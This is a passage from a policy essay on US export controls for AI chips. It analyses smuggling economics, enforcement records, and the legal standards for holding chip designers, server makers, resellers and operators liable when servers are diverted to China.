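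### Rules that keep changing

Companies find it hard to comply with rules that may not last. Miller & Chevalier, a law firm, noted that BIS planned to formally rescind the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule by 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year, but BIS did not do so until November. On 30 September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies that are at least half owned by a firm on certain restricted lists, and within weeks it suspended the change for a year. A distributor that had bought ownership data and trained its staff for that rule had, at least for the time being, wasted money that a competitor saved by waiting.

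The policy on sales to China has changed just as often. The government restricted the H20 and then relented, and months later, on 8 December 2025, it announced that it would allow sales of the much faster H200, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Someone who smuggled H200s in 2024 still broke the law, but a defence lawyer can tell the judge at sentencing that the government has since approved the same chip for Chinese buyers.

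The reversals also affect the amount of smuggling. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while the H20 restriction was in force. Black-market demand seemed to fall when the US government lifted the restriction, though China then limited H20 imports itself. Legal sales may therefore reduce smuggling, but only by giving Chinese buyers some of the computing power that the controls were meant to withhold. Tang and Tran concluded in February 2026 that the H200 decision would ease Chinese companies' shortage in the short term without slowing the country's effort to replace American chips.

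### At what risk does smuggling stop paying?

In February 2026, the maximum civil fine was twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever was higher. Peters told Congress that this was not enough to punish and deter.

Suppose a smuggler buys servers for V and makes a profit of π by reselling them in China. If caught, the smuggler loses the profit and pays a fine of 2V. With a probability p of being caught, smuggling breaks even when

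(1 − p) × π = p × 2V, so p = π ÷ (π + 2V)

Epoch AI lists one deal in which a broker bought servers for $180 million and resold them for about $230 million, a profit of about $50 million. The maximum fine would be $360 million, so smuggling would lose money on average if the chance of being caught were above about 12% (50 ÷ 410). Smugglers can accept a higher risk of being caught when Chinese buyers pay more.

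| Resale price compared with purchase price | Profit on a $180 million purchase | Chance of being caught at which smuggling stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 times (the deal above) | $50 million | 12% |
| 1.5 times | $90 million | 20% |
| 2 times | $180 million | 33% |

Epoch AI says that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Its median guess is that 25% of diverted compute is discovered. If every discovery led to a paid penalty, the first two deals in the table would lose money on average, yet smugglers keep making such deals. Part of the reason is probably that smugglers often don't pay a penalty even when their schemes are discovered. A newspaper may expose a scheme without anyone bringing charges, and a shell company may have no money left by the time BIS fines it. If the authorities penalise half of the discovered schemes and collect from half of those, the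 chance of paying is about 6%, and every deal in the table is profitable on average.

If a smuggler has a 6.25% chance of paying, the fine would have to be 15 times the profit to deter them. For the first deal that is $750 million, more than four times the purchase price. Doubling the chance of paying to 12.5% would also deter the smuggler, with today's maximum fine. So for deals with thin margins, hiring investigators who can trace assets looks like a better use of Congress's time than raising the maximum, especially when the smuggler couldn't pay a larger fine.

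Peters compared the maximum penalty under export controls with the one under arms-export law, which he put at about $1.2 million per unlawful transaction. On his figures, the arms-export maximum is higher only for deals worth less than about $600,000, the price of one and a half AI servers. For large chip deals, the existing export-control maximum is much higher.

The calculation omits several things, most importantly prison. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years, and many people would refuse a profitable deal at even a 2% risk of that, though a broker who never leaves China can ignore it. The smuggler must also pay for front companies, freight and bribes, which lower the profit. Repeat offenders face a greater risk than the formula implies, because one arrest often exposes their earlier deals. A large company also stands to lose its licences and reputation, which can cost far more than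 the fine and may deter it more than even the maximum penalty.

### What enforcement has achieved

BIS says that civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that indictments rose from 112 to 162. These totals cover all kinds of exports. Many of the 65 convictions in fiscal year 2025 involved goods such as guns, drones and aircraft parts.

The largest fines went to established companies for other kinds of technology. Cadence Design Systems paid $95 million over chip-design hardware and software, which was 88% of the civil penalties BIS imposed that year. Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million over chipmaking equipment, the maximum the law allowed, which implies sales of about $126 million. These companies have assets and want to keep exporting, so BIS can collect fines from them. A smaller fine, $1.5 million against Exyte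 Management, may matter more for data centres because it was for failing to prevent transfers within a country to companies on the Entity List. Sellers therefore can't assume their duties end at the border.

Enforcement against AI chip smugglers has so far led mostly to arrests and charges, including those over Super Micro servers. In a Texas case, the Justice Department announced in December 2025 that it had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. The seizure was large, but the deal in the worked example was more than three times that size. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls a crackdown "almost impossible" with BIS's resources. That is fair if the aim is to stop the trade, but it overstates the difficulty of breaking up the largest networks, which investigators have begun to do.

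Prices are the best sign that the controls hurt Chinese companies. A company that pays 1.5 to 2 times the normal price gets between half and two-thirds as many chips for its money. It also gets worse support because, according to ChinaTalk, Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips. Developers who train abroad have had to set up local companies and carry their data on hard drives. But high prices also reflect strong demand, so they can't show how much of the extra cost comes from enforcement. In 2024, several Chinese sellers and start-ups told reporters that restricted chips were easy to get.

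Epoch AI estimates that smuggling grew from about 169,000 chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, the year penalties rose twentyfold. The H20 restriction explains some of that growth, and most of the major arrests and charges came too late to affect it. Epoch AI thinks the break-up of several large operations may have reduced smuggling since then, but it has no estimate for 2026.

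## Which firm should answer when a chip goes astray?

Often, investigators cannot reach the smuggler, or the smuggler's company has no money left. The government then has to decide whether other firms in the supply chain should pay, including some that did nothing obviously wrong. A hypothetical case shows how much that decision depends on the legal standard the government picks.

### Forty missing servers

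An American designer sells 800 H200s to a server maker in Texas, which builds them into 100 servers. A reseller in Singapore buys the servers for $40 million and sells them on to a data-centre operator in Johor. The server maker's export licence names the operator as the end user and forbids resale without permission. Four months after delivery, the operator sells 40 of the servers to a shell company in Hong Kong, which sends them to an AI developer in Shenzhen.

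The server maker knew that the reseller had never ordered more than 15 servers. The reseller had a copy of the operator's electricity contract, which covered 600 kilowatts, enough for 60 servers at most. Its salesman remembers the operator asking whether the warranty would be valid in "North Asia". After the diversion, someone with a Hong Kong phone number asked the designer for help with a faulty chip. The serial number belonged to the Johor batch, but the designer's technician sent repair instructions without looking it up.

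Anyone who had all these facts would have been suspicious, but they were spread over three companies.

### Knowledge, reasonable care and strict liability

Under a knowledge standard, a firm is responsible for what it knew, and US export rules count awareness of a high probability as knowledge. Under a reasonable-care standard, it is responsible if it skipped precautions that a sensible firm in its position would have taken. Under strict liability, it is responsible even if it took every precaution.

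| Firm | Knowledge | Reasonable care | Strict liability for any diverted chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Probably not liable | Not for the diversion, but probably for the repair advice | Liable |
| Server maker | Probably not liable | Probably liable, since it never asked about power | Liable |
| Reseller | Arguable | Liable | Liable |
| Data-centre operator | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Shenzhen developer | Liable if it knew of the violation, but hard to reach | The same | Liable, but hard to reach |

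Under the knowledge standard, the reseller is worse off for having asked for the electricity contract, because prosecutors can use the evidence it obtained against it. A less diligent competitor would not have had that evidence on file. The ban on self-blinding helps, but it is hard to prove that a firm deliberately avoided a question that it may never have thought to ask.

Lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. A firm is at fault if it skips a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the loss the precaution would be expected to prevent:

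B < P × L

Here P is the reduction in the probability of the loss and L is the size of the loss. Suppose it would cost the reseller $10,000 to visit the site and call the electricity company. If 5% of such orders end in diversion and these checks would stop half of those, P is 2.5%. If L is $16 million, the price of the missing servers, the checks are worth $400,000. They would still be worth making if diversion were 30 times rarer. But the price of the servers is a poor measure of L, because the rules exist to protect national security and nobody knows how 320 extra chips in Shenzhen affect it.

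US sanctions law uses a standard close to reasonable care. The Treasury fined Epsilon Electronics, a Californian maker of car audio equipment, $4.073 million for selling about $3.4 million of goods to a company in Dubai when it had reason to know that they were meant for Iran, according to LexBlog. An exporter that reasonably could not have known would have had a defence, according to Steptoe's *Epsilon Electronics*. An appeals court later found that the Treasury had not justified treating the last five shipments like the first 34, as JD Supra's *Sanctions Penalty Reviewed By The D.C. Circuit Reversing $4M Penalty* explains. The standard therefore requires an agency to examine what the seller could have known at each sale, which is fair but slow.

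Strict liability avoids that inquiry and also affects how much a firm sells. Suppose 1% of servers go astray even when sellers check carefully. A careful seller that pays nothing for those losses has no reason to sell less in risky places, even though ten times the sales means ten times as many stray servers. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for those losses and so consider them when deciding how much to sell. But it might also stop selling to honest buyers in those places.

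### How strict is American law already?

BIS can already penalise some firms that unknowingly help others break export rules. In 2017 it accused the courier FedEx of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and other equipment to two organisations on the Entity List. BIS said that FedEx's screening software flagged a recipient only if its name exactly matched the listed name, even when the address was nearly identical. FedEx settled for $500,000 and then sued over the legal standard. It lost in 2022, when the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* that BIS could impose civil penalties for aiding a violation without proof of knowledge.

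The trial judge had found it reasonable to hold carriers to a higher standard because they are "repeat players" with the scale to understand the rules, according to Steptoe's *Shipping Carrier Sent Packing as Court Rejects Challenge*. That reasoning fits Nvidia or Dell better than a ten-person reseller. A firm's fault still affects the size of its fine, because Congress told the Commerce Department to consider culpability when setting penalty standards, according to JD Supra.

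Two years later the same court cancelled a $1 million fine against Amazon over illegal meat, poultry and plant products that outside sellers had sent from abroad to its warehouses. The D.C. Circuit's *Amazon Services LLC v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2024) held that providing a neutral service was not the "conscious and culpable participation" that liability for aiding someone usually requires. The judges relied on a 2023 Supreme Court decision that came after the FedEx ruling, so that ruling now looks less secure. But they distinguished export control as a matter of national security and noted that FedEx had faced a much harder test. The export-control statute rules out ordinary judicial review, so FedEx had to show an extreme error by the agency.

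A chip company would face the same obstacle. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act, an amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives, would treat any breach of its rules as a breach of the export-control statute and apply the same limits on review. It would probably also impose strict civil liability.

Even so, the FedEx ruling doesn't make the hypothetical designer liable for the missing servers. FedEx carried the prohibited parcels itself, while the designer made a lawful sale in Texas and had no part in the shipment from Johor. BIS would have to argue that the sale "caused" or aided the later crime, which would require a very broad reading of those words. A government that wants the designer to answer for diversion should give it a specific duty, such as checking the chips' locations, and penalise it for failing to do so.

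### The gatekeeper and the cheapest cost avoider

Legal scholars have two well-known ways of deciding which party to burden. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examines liability for private parties that can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate, such as an accountant who declines to sign false accounts. Under his conditions for such liability, penalties on the wrongdoer must be inadequate, and the gatekeeper must lack enough reason of its own to intervene. The gatekeeper must also be able to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost and stop it reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for help elsewhere.

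The invented case easily meets the first two, because the Shenzhen developer is beyond the reach of American courts and everyone above the operator earns money from the sale. The reseller is well placed to detect the problem because it has the electricity contract, but it is a weak gatekeeper, since an operator that one reseller turns away can try another. Far fewer companies build these servers in large numbers, so a server maker's refusal is much harder to get around. Kraakman's approach therefore points to the server maker, provided that firm makes the reseller hand over what it knows.

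The legal scholar Guido Calabresi looked instead for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can avoid a loss at the lowest cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) would hold liable the party best placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them and to act on that comparison, even if that party was not careless and never dealt with the wrongdoer.

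This approach suggests that the designer should be responsible, at least for finding missing chips. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only ping scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Spread over a million chips, that is about $1 each, or $800 for the Johor order, compared with $10,000 for the reseller's site visit. The estimate probably leaves out most of the work of following up chips that do not respond. A ping would also have revealed the loss only after the servers had left Johor, whereas a visit could have stopped the sale.

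The answer changes again if the operator keeps all the servers and rents them to the Shenzhen developer in breach of its licence. Neither a ping nor a site visit would reveal the rental. Only the company that runs the customer accounts could stop it cheaply, so under both theories the operator or its cloud provider should answer.

*The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of work by the economist Mario Rizzo, argues that courts cannot reliably identify which party could prevent harm at the lower cost when technology is changing and social costs are uncertain. Rizzo prefers strict liability because it does not require them to try. His point about technology applies to chips, since a working ping would move the cheapest check from the reseller to the designer within a year or two. But under strict liability, somebody still has to decide which firm is liable. A regulator that can collect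 cost data and revise its rules is probably better suited to making that decision than a judge deciding one case.

### Putting the duty on one firm or on all of them

The simplest scheme would make the designer responsible for everything. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) presents the bill as a requirement on advanced chip manufacturers. BIS could supervise a handful of designers far more easily than hundreds of resellers. However, if only the designer is liable for missing chips, a server maker has less reason to ask about electricity. The designer could pass liability on through its contracts, but it would then be deciding what each seller must check, which is BIS's job.

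Layered duties keep every firm alert, but they can be weaker than they look. If the designer, server maker and reseller each have an independent 50% chance of spotting a bad order, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will. If all three rely on the same signed end-user statement, the chance stays near 50%. Giving another firm a duty therefore helps mainly when it checks a different fact. In the Johor case, BIS could have required the reseller to confirm the power supply, the server maker to compare the order with the reseller's history, and the designer to compare repair requests with delivery records.

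A shared registry would help with the last of these, even though smugglers would not report an illegal sale to it. If it had listed the 800 serial numbers against the Johor address, the technician handling the repair request could have looked up one number and seen that the chip was not supposed to be in Hong Kong.

Resellers have a commercial reason to dislike this idea. Their business depends largely on knowing who wants servers, and a supplier that could search the registry might approach their customers directly. A registry that only confirmed whether a serial number matched a stated country would avoid most of this problem. Competition law could also hinder sharing. Egan and Heim recommended that the US government publish guidance on how cloud providers can exchange information under antitrust law, and chip sellers would want similar guidance before sharing information about a customer.

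### Contracts and safe harbours

A designer can also pass duties down the chain by contract. It might require the server maker to demand inspection rights from the reseller, which would demand them from the operator. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes regulators in several industries who already require firms to reserve a right to inspect third parties and to punish those that break the rules. An inspector with such a right could have found that there were 60 servers in Johor instead of the expected 100.

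Enforcing the contract is harder. The designer would probably have no direct claim against an operator with which it had no contract, and a lawsuit would not bring the servers back from Shenzhen. Its effective sanction is refusing to supply the firm again. Van Loo warns that poorly designed schemes give private enforcers a great deal of unaccountable power. A company as dominant as Nvidia could put a reseller out of business over a suspicion it never had to explain. If governments rely on contracts, they should at least require the supplier to give reasons and let the reseller appeal.

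A safe harbour protects a firm from penalties if it has taken specified steps, even if a chip is later diverted. The Department of Commerce proposed one for exporters in 2004, along with a new definition of knowledge, but the older definition is still in force. With a safe harbour, a careful seller knows in advance what will protect it, rather than having to hope for a smaller fine, as it would under strict liability.

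Firms may follow the list and stop thinking, or insiders may defeat the checks, as they allegedly did at Super Micro. A useful safe harbour would therefore require evidence from someone outside the deal, such as the electricity company, and would not cover a firm that had ignored a contradiction in its own files. The Johor reseller would not be covered, because it held a contract for enough power to run 60 servers but sold 100. The server maker would be covered only if it had asked to see that contract.

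Combining these measures seems better than relying on any one. The designer would be responsible for running the location checks and following up failures, and the server maker for the decision to ship. The reseller would be responsible for what it told the designer and server maker, and the operator for the machines and their users. Each firm could earn protection by doing its own part well, but not by collecting signatures.

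### What banks learned about checking customers

For decades, banks have had to check their customers and report suspicious transactions. Regulators can punish a bank whose controls are too weak, even if it did not launder money on purpose.

In fiscal year 2023 the US Treasury's financial-crimes unit received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports, or roughly 12,600 a day, as well as 20.8 million routine reports of large cash transactions. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, a median of 4% of the suspicious activity reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. That figure understates their value, because investigators also search the database without telling the bank. Banks report a lot because they risk a penalty for failing to report but rarely for reporting too much. BIS could never read that many reports, so it would do better to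 demand only a few specific kinds, such as reports of failed location checks that the seller cannot explain within a month.

Compliance costs small banks proportionally more. The GAO studied 11 banks and found that direct compliance costs in 2018 were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Banks also turn customers away rather than investigate them. In a GAO survey published in 2018, an estimated 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. Some of those customers were surely criminals, but others ran honest businesses that handled a lot of cash. Malaysian data centres could be turned away in the same way. Suppliers and lenders pulled back in November 2026, which suggests that some already have been.

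Chips are easier to monitor than money in some ways. A bank processes millions of payments, most of them small, while a server maker might ship a few hundred large orders a year and can examine each one closely. Chips also have serial numbers, unlike the dollars in an account. But banks see their customers' transactions every day and can freeze an account, while a reseller may never hear from a buyer again after one sale. The law also protects banks from customers who sue them over a suspicious activity report, and chip sellers would need similar protection if BIS wanted them to report freely.

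### What conflict minerals add

A 2010 US law made companies trace materials through a long foreign supply chain. Public companies whose products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold must investigate whether the metal came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups have profited from mining. They must report the results to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which expected initial compliance to cost $3–4 billion.

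According to the GAO, about two-thirds of the companies that filed their first reports in 2014 could not say where their minerals had come from. In 2024 the GAO reported that it had found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in the eastern Congo. Many other things affect that conflict, so this does not prove that tracing is useless, but it is a reason not to treat completed paperwork as success.

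An electronics company may be many steps from a mine, but a few hundred smelters and refiners process most of the metal, so industry programmes audit them instead of every mine. Chip designers and large server makers are the equivalent bottleneck in the chip trade.

Otherwise the two trades differ greatly. A phone maker checks its suppliers and can drop one that won't answer, while a chip designer has to check on buyers who already have the goods. Chips keep their serial numbers, whereas smelting destroys the evidence of where metal came from. The minerals law also mainly requires disclosure, so a company can lawfully report that it doesn't know where its tin came from. A chip exporter that doesn't know where its servers went may have missed a crime.

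### Whose case is strongest?

Industry has a good argument about fairness. In the Amazon case, the D.C. Circuit repeated the Supreme Court's warning that without limits, "ordinary merchants could become liable for any misuse of their goods". The Johor designer sold its chips lawfully, and the operator hid the crime from everyone. The technology industry group ITI (2025) wanted Congress to support a study of location checks before requiring them. A study makes sense for those checks, but it is a weak reason to delay less burdensome duties, such as comparing repair requests with delivery records.

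Security advocates reply that paper checks fail whenever someone in the chain is willing to lie. The Super Micro charges strengthened their argument, and Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes how the charges made the bill more urgent. A duty attached to the chip still works when an operator lies on the paperwork. That is a strong reason to give the designer some responsibility, but the designer shouldn't have to pay for every loss, because chips can be stolen even if its location check works perfectly. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days.

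Fines threaten smaller resellers more than compliance costs do. A compliance officer who costs $150,000 a year adds $1,500 to the cost of each server at a firm that sells 100 a year, and $15 at one that sells 10,000. Even $1,500 is little compared with the price of a $400,000 server. But the maximum fine for the 40 missing servers would be $32 million, which could bankrupt a small firm after one honest mistake. Nor would it do much to deter a dishonest reseller with $2 million in assets, which can lose only that $2 million. BIS could instead require resellers to buy insurance or post a bond. An insurer would then have its own money at risk, so it would also want to see the electricity contract.

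Importing countries would bear many of these burdens without a vote on them. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to check locations, but argues that a government mandate would create the impression of deepening US control. Strict liability would make this worse, since the easiest way for a seller to avoid a fine would be to stop selling to the country. A safe harbour that accepted inspections by Malaysian officials, with BIS free to audit a sample, would give the host government a role and let honest operators in Johor show that they comply.
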